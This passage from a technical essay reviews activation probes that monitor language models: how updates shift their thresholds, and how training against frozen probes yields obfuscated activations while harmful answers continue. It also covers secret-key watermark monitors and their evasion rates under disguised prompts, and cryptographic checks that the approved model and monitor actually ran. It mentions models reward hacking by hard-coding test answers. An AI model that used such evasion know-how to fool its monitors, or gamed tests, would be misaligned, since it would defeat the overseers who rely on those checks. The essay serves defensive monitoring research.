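Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first nine tests, which all started from a base model and used raw-text prompts. The other nine tests mostly started from models already trained for chat and used their chat format, so Shire and Kim cannot say whether the kind of update or the format was responsible. Shifting every score by the same amount, as in the example, explained much of the change in the false-positive rate but not all of it. In a group of 63 combinations of update and layer, it predicted the change to within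 a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases, and in 90.5% when the spread of the scores was also allowed to change.

A threshold can also be poor before any update. Tsatsos used the default threshold of 0.5 after the sigmoid without adjusting it to any data. On the base models used to train them, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

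### When the ranking fails too

Some updates do damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested frozen probes on two open models in 2,520 combinations of monitor, update, layer and training run. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, was nearly harmless. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, and it never dropped below 0.70, the study's threshold for an unusable probe. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 54% when LoRA was applied to a quantised model. About one in seven fine-tuning cases ended below 0.70.

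Performance fell sharply in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that predict whether the model will refuse. When probes were retrained on the updated models, half of them recovered at least 98% of the performance that the frozen probes had lost. The updated models usually still encoded the information, but along a different direction.

These results are hard to reconcile with the small changes in the other two studies. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA, and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009, compared with 0.037. The studies used different models, data and monitoring tasks, and probed different tokens. Shire and Kim do not explain the difference. Until someone does, operators have no good basis for assuming that a probe's ranking will hold after a particular update.

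A short or well-meant update is not necessarily safe either. In Shire and Kim's experiments, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as fine-tuning on general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. The damage was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 or 400. They ran the training only once for each kind of data, so repeated runs could give different figures.

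*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* proposes a repair that needs no labelled examples. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the map to new activations before the probe reads them. This restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it, but it does not reliably restore the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried the repair, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another.

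Choosing a new threshold worked better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the false-positive rate was then within about 2% of its target in all nine tests. The new threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% afterward with the new threshold. To find such losses, the operator also needs labelled harmful prompts.

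None of these updates targeted the monitor. When a model is trained to lower the probe's score, the score may fall while the behaviour continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this risk for frozen probes.

### Who may write to the weights

When a company hosts a model and locks its weights, users can send prompts but cannot change the model, the probe or the threshold. Tamper resistance depends on access control inside the company, which has to cover everyone who can publish a new version of the weights, load an adapter or change a threshold. The company should release the weights, probe, threshold and rule for combining scores together, and the engine should reject new weights until someone has measured how well the probe works on them. LMSM's startup check would not catch an outdated probe, because the updated model's activations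 would still come from the right layer and have the right length.

The stored harmless prompts need the same protection as the weights. Shire and Kim found that someone who can add to them can push the new threshold so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. Hardware may offer stronger protection for the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights among the ten most important projects in the field.

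A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the training data, which gives them indirect write access to the weights. The provider still runs the training and the engine, so the customer cannot leave out the probe. To keep it that way, the provider should accept training data but not finished weights, and load each customer's adapter only for that customer's requests. If it accepts adapters made elsewhere, it could require a certificate like the one Dahlem and Vieira propose, which limits what the adapter can read.

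Each adapter also counts as an update. Before deploying it, the provider has to measure the probe's false-positive and detection rates with the adapter in place, and set a separate threshold if necessary. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a larger set would give a more stable threshold. Keeping the adapter separate from the model's weights makes it easy to remove but does not protect the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, separate and merged adapters damaged the probe almost equally.

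The provider can also screen the training data, although Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. It can use defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that these defences require central control over fine-tuning, which the publisher of an open model does not have.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can control write access to them, except on a copy that someone hosts and locks. The developer therefore has to act before release, by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model as an attacker would to see what it can then do, and giving access to a limited group while the model can still be withdrawn. Tying a model to particular secure chips would preserve some control, but nobody could run such a model freely, and Casper and colleagues expect this approach to suit only niche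 uses. They knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

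## Whether the monitor survives optimisation against it

Optimisation against a monitor systematically lowers its scores because it keeps whatever reduces them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifts them by accident. Such optimisation can happen in training, when a developer rewards the model for low scores and so changes its weights, or in use, when an attacker tries many prompts on a model whose weights stay fixed.

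Either process may lead to obfuscated activations, internal states that the monitor scores as harmless while the unwanted behaviour continues. Research has shown that such states are possible. A probe is exposed to this problem because its score depends on an activation that the user's prompt helps to determine. An access matrix is not, because User B cannot change what a cell contains by requesting the payroll file.

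### Why developers train on a monitor's scores

Most safety training rewards answers that look good to a person or another model, so a model may learn to produce such answers without the intended change in behaviour. Training on a probe's score might make this harder, because the probe reads the model's activations rather than its text. But that training may also make the probe unreliable as a monitor, which is why the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

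*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied training against deception detectors in a coding environment where models naturally cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Obfuscation emerged in this environment, although earlier work had found it only in artificial settings that directly rewarded harmful output. Some models stayed honest, while others became deceptive by obfuscating either their activations or their policy (what they write).

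### Training against a frozen probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that change along with the model. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

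They first trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Then, at each of up to 50 steps, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the training software adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

For a single probe with score z, where a positive score means harmful, L_probe is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over the answer's tokens. A token with a score of 1.0 contributes 2, and a token with a score of −1 or lower contributes nothing. L_KL penalises drift of the model's next-token probabilities from the original model's on ordinary, harmless exchanges, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

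With frozen probes, L_probe fell to zero, but the models went on giving harmful answers. The activations had moved as a group across the probe's fixed boundary. The earlier example probe, with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, can illustrate this. Suppose it reads one harmful and one harmless activation, and training subtracts half of w from each:

| | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
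| Harmful | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.0 | (1.25, −1.25, 1.5) | −2.25 |
| Harmless | (0.5, 1, 1) | −1.25 | (−0.25, 0.75, 2) | −4.5 |

Both activations now count as harmless, and L_probe is zero for both. But their scores are still 2.25 apart, so a probe with a higher bias could separate them as well as before. L_probe does not depend on what the model writes, and the drift penalty covers only harmless exchanges, so a shift like this can satisfy the whole objective without improving the model's behaviour.

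### Updating the probe during training

In the second version of the experiment, the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model. They ran the same labelled answers through the current model and continued training the probe on the new activations. In the small example, the update could cancel the shift by raising the bias by 3.25. Shifting all the activations together then no longer helps the model, and it has more to gain from giving different answers. By the end, some of the probes had turned about 90 degrees from their starting direction.

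The researchers also tried fitting a new probe from scratch after every step, and replacing the single probe with a group of 16 that read non-linear features and flag a token if any of them fires. The table shows harmfulness on 40 held-out requests, scored from 0 to 1 by another model. The last two columns give the AUROC of a new linear probe trained after fine-tuning. For each run, they picked the checkpoint that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts while keeping at least 95% of the model's usefulness.

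| Trained against | Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | New each step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
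| 16 non-linear probes | Updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | New each step | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The two frozen rows matter most for monitoring. An operator who relied on the frozen probe would have seen the alarms stop and might have concluded that the model had become safe, when it still gave harmful answers to most of the same requests. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness in that model about as well as before, so the training had defeated one probe without removing the information it was meant to detect.

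The low scores with updated probes somewhat overstate how well the method works. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish", or gave a useless answer that looked like compliance. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text.

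The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers measured how often Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its stated beliefs when pressed to lie. This rate rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. It was highest, at 0.75, with 16 linear probes. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained model disputed the premise.

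Fresh honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data used to train the probes, compared with 0.99 for the original model. On the questions that measured honesty under pressure, training the model lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.73 to between 0.69 and 0.72, but the monitor was already weak before that training.

### What a determined adversary could still do

These experiments weaken the case for a blanket ban on training against probes, but they do not show that the probes withstand an adversary. The developer ran the training, chose the labelled examples and wanted the behaviour to improve. The main test of fresh probes also used answers from a dataset, so it measured whether the trained model still represents harm in text it did not write. Probes might work less well on a model that had learned to hide its own harmful answers.

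The researchers tried two attacks on the finished models. One searched automatically for a suffix to add to the request, and the other supplied the opening words of the answer. The models trained with updated probes had harmfulness scores of at most 0.14 under either attack. But the suffix search was a weak test, since it lowered the scores of the untrained Mistral and Llama models to 0.52 and 0.34, below their scores on plain requests. Neither attack took the probes into account, and the paper says that its results cannot establish security.

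Someone who can fine-tune the model has an easier way to get harmful output. After the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes was fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual refusals intact, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small update their method makes.

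### A direction that only the provider knows

A user of a hosted model cannot change its weights but can keep rewording a request to get past the monitor. *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is meant to make this harder by keeping part of the monitor secret. Activation watermarking picks a random direction and trains the model to represent harm along it, whereas a normal probe relies on a direction the model already uses.

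The secret key is a seed for a random number generator, which produces a vector w with as many entries as an activation. Before any training, w is unrelated to anything the model computes. In GPT-2, where each activation has 768 entries, a random w would usually be almost at right angles to any given activation.

The monitor measures alignment with the cosine,

c = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Aremu and colleagues then fine-tune the model on harmful and harmless answers. For each token, the loss is

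- KL − λ · r · c in a harmful answer;
- KL + λ · r · c in a harmless one.

KL again penalises drift from the original model, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. Reducing the loss turns harmful activations towards w and harmless ones away from it. The factor r rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the scored tokens. In a harmful answer of 120 tokens whose first harmful token is number 20, r is 0 at that token, 0.5 at token 70 and 1 at the end. The watermark therefore skips the harmless opening and is strongest where the harm is most explicit.

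When the model is in use, the provider averages c over the tokens of each answer and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it chose using harmless answers. This takes one extra calculation per token and doesn't require a second model.

The provider chooses the direction but cannot specify when the model will use it, because the model learns when to use it from examples. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a model that checks text for harmful content, marked where the harm began in each training answer, so its mistakes can carry over to the watermark.

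The fine-tuning also affects the model's other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B, the main test model, fell from 84% to 77% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on four of the six benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

### The security game

Aremu and colleagues use a game to define a successful attack. The attacker knows how the monitor works but not the key, may send any number of prompts, and sees the model's answers but not the alarms. The attacker wins by getting at least one harmful answer without setting off an alarm on any prompt.

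In a second game, the provider trains the model to remember a random secret, such as a fictional person's password, and the attacker must recover it without triggering an alarm. In a test with 20 fictional people, the provider gave each person a separate secret direction so that an alarm would also identify whose data had leaked. The monitor identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With the threshold set to flag one harmless request in 10,000, it also detected about 80% of prompts aimed at a person's data. The test prompts included role play and hypothetical questions, but no attacker was searching for a way past the monitor.

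For misuse more generally, the paper reports a gain of up to 52% over guard models, which are separate language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The figure appears to be a difference in AUROC. On translated requests, the watermark had an AUROC of about 0.95 and the guard model LlamaGuard had 0.44, which is worse than chance. The watermark's advantage over QwenGuard, a stronger guard model, was never more than 0.12.

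The next table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones:

| How the request was disguised | LlamaGuard | QwenGuard | Activation probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding or misspelling | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Nested fiction | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translation | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search for a prefix | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

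The watermark beat both guard models in every case and the probe in three of four, but it missed a third to two thirds of harmful answers. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that attackers without the key, however much computing power they have, "cannot reliably evade detection".

Most of these attacks were not aimed at the monitor either. The first three disguises followed fixed templates. According to the paper's appendix, the automated search favoured prompts that produced an unsafe answer, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

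Aremu and colleagues also tested the key more directly. They collected prompts that produced harmful answers and evaded the detector for one key, then tried them against detectors with other keys. Fewer of the prompts escaped detection, so the key provides some protection. Some still escaped, apparently because certain harmful answers produce a weak signal whatever the key. An attacker who finds such an answer can evade the detector without learning w.

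### A secret key and a secret design

Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A provider that relies on hiding its probe's design may have to invent a new monitor if the details leak. Keeping only a key secret would let the provider publish the method, have outsiders test it, and replace the key after a leak.

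Activation watermarking follows this principle only in part. Changing the key requires fine-tuning the model again, because it has learned to use the old direction. Fine-tuning took about four hours on a single GPU for Qwen2.5-7B, but a provider would also have to repeat the safety tests and set a new threshold, and the cost would be far higher for a large commercial model. The length of a cryptographic key also indicates how hard it is to guess. Activation watermarking has no similar measure of security, because an attacker can sometimes succeed without guessing the key.

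If the key leaks, an attacker can test prompts on a private copy of the monitor, and the provider never sees the failed attempts. In the experiment with several keys, the researchers kept only prompts that evaded the detector with the matching key. The provider must therefore keep w secret as well as prevent changes to it. Anderson's requirements do not include secrecy, and the access matrix in the payroll example would still work if every user had a copy of it.

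The game assumes that the attacker never learns whether an alarm went off, but a release gate like LMSM's reveals this by replacing blocked answers with a fixed refusal. An attacker could learn from each refusal which wordings to avoid. If the provider instead records alarms silently and reviews them later, it protects the key better but lets the harmful answer out. A reference monitor cannot do this because it has to refuse forbidden operations.

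The model's own weights also contain information about the key, since fine-tuning trained the model to shift its activations towards w. Aremu and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see weights or activations, which excludes anyone who has downloaded an open model. They also treat users, not the model, as the adversary, so they leave open whether a model could learn to recognise or suppress its own watermark. Training could suppress the watermark even if the model had no information about the key. The models in the frozen-probe experiments were never given w, but their loss depended on the probe's score, which was enough to move their activations. A provider that wants to keep a watermark useful should therefore keep the watermark's alarms out of the training reward.

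### More probes and newer probes

If attackers can get past one probe, a natural response is to use several. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on the small model Gemma-3-1B. They trained the model against one probe or ten, then checked the results with two held-out probes and two probes trained afterwards.

One method used probes only to choose which of its own answers the model should learn to prefer. The separate probes had an AUROC of 0.938 after training against one probe and 0.994 after training against ten. New probes scored 0.926 and 0.992. The model also produced toxic text less often, in 14% to 15% of cases instead of 23%. The second method put the probe's score directly into the loss, as in the experiments on harmfulness, and the model learned to evade the training probes slightly. Their AUROC was 0.942 to 0.958, compared with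 0.974 after training without a probe penalty. New probes recovered most or all of that drop, scoring 0.957 to 0.973, so Wehner and Fritz conclude that operators who can retrain their probes have little need for an ensemble. They ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy.

These small losses can be consistent with the complete failure of the frozen probes on Mistral and Llama, which happened largely because all the scores shifted together. Such a shift does not change AUROC, so a high AUROC in Gemma does not show that a fixed threshold would still have worked.

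Using several linear probes does not rule out such a shift. If ten probes have linearly independent weights and the activation has more than ten numbers, a single change to the activation can lower all ten scores by any chosen amount. The model might not be able to make that change without losing abilities, and finding it may take more effort than evading one probe. But the frozen group of 16 non-linear probes failed as badly as the single linear one, so adding probes doesn't necessarily make evasion much harder in practice.

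Refitting has better evidence and needs little data (each of the Gemma probes needed only 500 examples). It restores a monitor as long as the model still represents the behaviour in a form a probe can detect. It also requires labelled examples of the current model's behaviour. A provider can collect these during its own training runs, but it may not know about an attack that the monitor has never flagged. Until the next refit, the attacker also faces a fixed probe.

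All of this can make attacks harder. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) found activation monitors more robust than text classifiers against attackers with various levels of access. None of these studies proves a limit on how often an attacker can succeed, and Aremu and colleagues list such a proof as an open problem.

Making evasion harder still matters if an alarm has consequences, such as the loss of an account. Suppose a monitor misses 68% of harmful answers, as the watermark did under automated search, and each miss is independent. The chance of obtaining ten harmful answers without an alarm is then 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. However, an attacker can reuse a prompt that the monitor missed, with small changes. The misses are then not independent, and the chance of escaping detection ten times could be far higher.

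## Proving that the approved model and monitor were run

An operator can test a probe on one model and then serve another, by mistake or to save money. Users see only text, so they cannot tell. In Anderson's scheme, certification required showing that the real system corresponds to the analysed one. For an activation monitor, this means showing which weights the engine loaded, which probe and threshold it used, and whether the declared computation took place. Several techniques can provide part of this evidence, and they differ in what they prove and whom the recipient must trust.

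### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If an operator publishes hashes of the approved weights, probe, threshold and rule for combining scores, anyone who holds the files can recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones. A match proves to that person that the files are the approved ones, but it doesn't prove that the engine loaded them.

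A Merkle tree makes it possible to check a large file one part at a time. It is built by hashing each block of the file, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With 1,024 blocks, someone who knows the root needs ten other hashes to check any one block.

Weights can also change after the engine has loaded them. *Tessera* (2026) describes a system that streams encrypted weights to chips in edge devices. In its current design, an attacker with physical access to the memory can flip bits in the encrypted weights, and the chip then decrypts and uses the damaged weights without raising an alarm. The paper proposes adding a Merkle tree whose root stays in a protected part of the chip, so that a mismatch would stop the transfer.

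An operator might want to keep its monitor's threshold secret but prove later that it had not changed it. To do this, it can combine the threshold with a long random number, called a salt, and publish a hash of the two as a commitment. Without the salt, anyone could find a two-decimal threshold by hashing all 101 values from 0 to 1 and looking for a match. The commitment conceals the threshold until the operator reveals it with the salt, and the operator cannot later pass off a different threshold as the original. This proves to an auditor what the operator chose and when, but the operator could still have served requests with another threshold.

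### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program from other software on the machine. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, it disables debugging features that could alter the program, and it can produce a signed document proving that it runs the expected code, a process called attestation. If the attested code also checks the hashes of the weights, probe and threshold when it loads them, the document covers them indirectly.

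Attestation relies on trust in the hardware and the keys behind the signature. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages these keys by default. They add that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. Attestation also identifies the code without showing that it is correct. If Zhang and colleagues had attested the altered version of LMSM that mixed up evidence between requests, the signature would still have been valid.

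A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. The statement might be that the weights behind a given commitment produce a given answer to a given prompt. The verifier needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware, but generating the proof is very slow for a whole language model. One such system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove an answer that LLaMA2-13B had taken about 10 seconds to generate.

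### Committing to the activations

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) propose a check that takes much less computation and covers only a sample of the model's run. The client has a copy of the model's public weights but lacks the computing power to run it, so it pays a cloud service to do so. The service commits to the residual stream after every layer, and the client then checks some of the entries.

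The commitments rely on polynomials. Take the earlier activation (2, −1, 0.5), and treat its entries as the values of a curve at x = 0, 1 and 2. Exactly one curve of degree two or less passes through all three points:

f(x) = 2.25x² − 5.25x + 2

The commitment is the value of f at a secret point τ, in a disguised form that lets a verifier test certain equations without learning the number. Suppose the client asks for the entry at x = 1, and the service answers −1. Since f(x) + 1 is zero at x = 1, it divides exactly by x − 1:

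f(x) + 1 = (x − 1)(2.25x − 3)

The service sends the disguised value of 2.25x − 3 at τ, and the client tests the equation there. If τ were 7, both sides would equal 76.5. If the service falsely claimed that the entry was 0, it would need to divide f(x) by x − 1 exactly, but that division leaves a remainder.

Someone who knew τ was 7 could still cheat by sending 75.5 ÷ 6 as the quotient. The scheme therefore needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates τ, publishes the disguised values everyone will use, and destroys τ. Several parties can do this together so that no one has to trust a single party. The real scheme uses whole numbers from an enormous range and polynomials in several variables. Moving from one variable to two cut the time to fit a polynomial to 4,096 values from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

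A check has four steps:

1. The service runs the model, commits to the activations, and sends the answer with a 48-byte root that fixes all the commitments.
2. The client then picks the layers and entries to check, using fresh random numbers.
3. For each entry, the service reveals the value and the inputs from which the model should have computed it, with proofs that they match the root.
4. The client recomputes the entry from those inputs with its own copy of the weights, and accepts it if the difference is within a set tolerance.

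The tolerance allows for small rounding differences between machines. The commitment stops the service from changing its reported activations afterwards, but a service that ran a cheaper model could commit to that model's activations without any inconsistency. It is therefore essential to compare the reported activations with ones recomputed from the approved weights.

For a 512-token run on LLaMA2-13B, the service's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the inference time. The client's took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%, and required no GPU. The two sides exchanged 880 bytes, not counting the data for the recomputation. A one-time setup also produces 80.6 megabytes of public data.

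### What sampling can miss

Suppose the service has altered one layer. Let p be the chance that the client checks that layer, ρ the share of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k the number of entries the client samples there. Ignoring the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography, Baser and colleagues prove that the service escapes detection with a probability of at most

1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

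If p is 0.5, ρ is 1% and k is 100, this comes to about 68%. If a service cheated in the same way on 20 requests, and the client made a fresh random choice for each, the probability that it would escape detection every time is at most about one in 2,000. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a provider that habitually runs a cheaper model, but it can easily miss a single altered request, and a reference monitor has to handle every request correctly.

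In tests of such cost-cutting, the method caught 92% of cases where the service replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, 99% where it skipped layers, and 90% where it secretly used 4-bit arithmetic.

Detection also depends on which layers the client checks. When the client always checked the layers that most influenced the output, a service that knew this could tamper with other layers without ever being caught, but only 4% of those changes altered the output. When the client chose layers at random, 19.8% of the changes went undetected, and 10.6% both went undetected and altered the output.

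Baser and colleagues aim to catch changes that affect the output, which is reasonable for a client who is buying text. Verifying a monitor requires a stricter standard. Palit and colleagues lowered a toxicity probe's score by removing features that had no effect on the next token, so a service could defeat a probe without changing the answer. An auditor of the monitor should always check the layers that supply the probe's input, regardless of how much they affect the output.

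The method also doesn't cover the probe. A linear probe looks easy to add, because its score is a weighted sum of numbers the service has already committed to. But the verifier would need the probe's weights, and an ordinary user could use those to find prompts that evade the monitor. An independent auditor would therefore be a better verifier.

### Running the model again

The simplest alternative is to run the model a second time and compare the results. TOPLOC, an earlier method, does this with a short fingerprint of the largest activations in the last layer. The verifier already has the complete text, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. Baser and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA2-13B:

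| | zkLLM (full proof) | TOPLOC (rerun) | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the service | 803 s | 141 ms | 98.6 ms |
| Time for the verifier | 3.95 s | 81 ms | 12 ms |
| GPU memory for the verifier | None | 71 GB | None |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 83% | 96% |

The detection rates probably make TensorCommitments look better than it is, since Baser and colleagues designed some of the attacks to leave the last layer's fingerprint almost unchanged. By rerunning a request, an auditor can compare any layer whose activations the service has kept, without a trusted setup. The auditor can also apply the approved probe to see what score the request should have received.

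To rerun a request, the auditor needs the weights, a large GPU and the user's prompt, which may be private. The tests of LMSM showed that rounding can change the decision on an identical request, so a mismatch close to the threshold is not evidence of cheating. A rerun also shows what the engine should have done, which may differ from what it did.

### A certificate for an adapter

Dahlem and Vieira prove a much narrower statement, about an adapter file instead of a computation. The publisher of an adapter BA keeps the read factor A secret because it may be valuable, but proves that A = CM for some matrix C (called K earlier). This is the condition under which the adapter ignores everything the monitor M does not read.

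M is public. Anyone can compute it from the open base model, which takes 86 milliseconds per layer on GPT-2, so the publisher cannot substitute a weaker monitor. The publisher commits to A and C with a salted hash and releases B openly. A hash of the commitment and the other public information then determines ten random vectors. For each vector r, the publisher gives a zero-knowledge proof that

Ar = C(Mr)

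The small probe from earlier has M = (1.5, 0.5, −2). An honest publisher might have C = 2 and A = (3, 1, −4). For r = (1, 2, 1), Mr is 0.5, so C(Mr) is 1, and Ar is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If a dishonest publisher changes A to (3, 1, −3), which is not a multiple of M, Ar becomes 2 while C(Mr) is still 1, so the check fails. The publisher has to commit to C before seeing r, because otherwise they could choose C = 4 and pass the check. With ten vectors and about 8,000 possible values for each entry, a false A passes with probability at most about 2⁻¹³⁰.

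The check uses whole numbers and requires exact equality. Allowing a tolerance would be dangerous because nothing limits the size of B, and a large B could amplify even a tiny deviation in A. Dahlem and Vieira used the proof checker Lean to verify the central linear algebra, but not the cryptographic argument.

Proving the equation for one GPT-2 layer takes 6.4 seconds without the salted commitment, and the 5.5-kilobyte proof takes 96 milliseconds to verify. With the salted commitment, proving takes 48 seconds, and the 6.0-kilobyte proof takes 347 milliseconds to verify. For all 12 layers with salted commitments, proving takes 555 seconds and verification takes 4.1 seconds. The publisher proves the equation only once per release because it holds for every prompt, whereas zkLLM requires a new proof for every answer.

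A customer or regulator who never sees A learns that the committed adapter satisfies the equation. The company serving the adapter must have A, and also receives C and the salt. Before loading the adapter, the company's software checks that A matches the commitment and satisfies the equation exactly. Checking the equation takes 31 milliseconds per layer, and checking the commitment takes a one-time 1.2 seconds per layer.

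The guarantee doesn't cover a compromised serving endpoint, which could submit the approved adapter to this check and then run a different one. The certificate also doesn't prove that the company runs the monitor M. Restricting an adapter to what M reads offers little protection if nobody computes M's readings during inference.

### The secure weight module

Hardware that accepts only a few operations would give a compromised endpoint less opportunity to do this. Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and perform all of the model's computation. A trusted execution environment isolates software on an ordinary processor, whereas the module would have no operating system or drivers and would accept only a small set of commands, mainly for inference.

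The weights would be stored in write-once memory, kept apart from the memory for prompts, activations and outputs. A separate circuit would check that the chip performed only valid operations. Before loading the weights, the developer could use remote attestation to confirm that the device was genuine and correctly configured. A device this simple might also be easier to verify formally, which fits Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small.

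The complete module does not exist yet, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production. They report estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing tamper resistance against state-level attackers. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, and leave open who would hold the keys for attestation and for encrypting the weights.

The module's main purpose is to prevent theft, and an activation monitor would complicate its design. Exporting activations to an outside probe would widen an interface that designers want to keep as narrow as possible. A probe inside the module would avoid this, but operators need to change thresholds and refit probes more often than write-once memory would allow. The probe would therefore need its own rewritable memory, with strict control over who can write to it.

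Other secure facilities could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres with strictly separated systems, one-way data links and formally verified protocols, and concludes that operators could build them now with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first revision of a standard for this level of protection, covers facility and hardware requirements that operators must plan for years ahead.

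### One request, from approved weights to released text

Suppose a company serves an open model with a customer's adapter, an approved probe and a threshold of 0.5. A user publishes one of the service's answers, which explains how to break into a corporate network. An auditor wants to know whether the approved system released it. The table shows which links each method covers.

| Method | Approved files | Files in memory | Model's layers | Probe and threshold | Released text |
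|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or commitment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ServeGuard | Adapter only | Adapter, until the check ends | No | No | No |
| TensorCommitments | Indirectly | Indirectly | A sample | Not yet | No |
| Rerun | Indirectly | Indirectly | Within a tolerance | Shows the expected score | No |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | If the commitment is to the approved weights | Indirectly | Yes | If the proof includes them | No |
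| Attestation | If the code checks hashes | If the hardware protects memory | If the code is correct | If the attested code includes them | If the attested code includes the gate |
| Secure weight module (proposed) | If attestation covers them | Yes | Yes | If the module includes them | If the module includes the gate |

"Indirectly" means that activations or answers consistent with the approved weights are evidence that the engine used those weights.

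The auditor compares hashes and confirms that the approved files are on the company's disks. A rerun gives the request a score of 0.73, so the gate should have withheld the answer. Either the engine loaded different files, the probe did not run, or the gate did not act on the result. LMSM's execution record could show whether the evaluation took place, but the company's engine writes that record.

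An attested gate could settle more of this by signing each released text together with the decision and the hashes of the weights, probe and threshold. If the published answer had no valid signature, either an engine outside the scheme would have produced it or the user would have made it up. If the rerun had instead given a score of 0.22, every component could have worked as declared, and the error would be in the probe's classification.

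## Proving that the monitor's verdict is right

If the published answer scores 0.22 on the rerun, the company applied its policy correctly but still released instructions for breaking into a network. To rule this out in advance, someone would have to prove that every harmful answer scores above the threshold, which requires an exact definition of a harmful answer.

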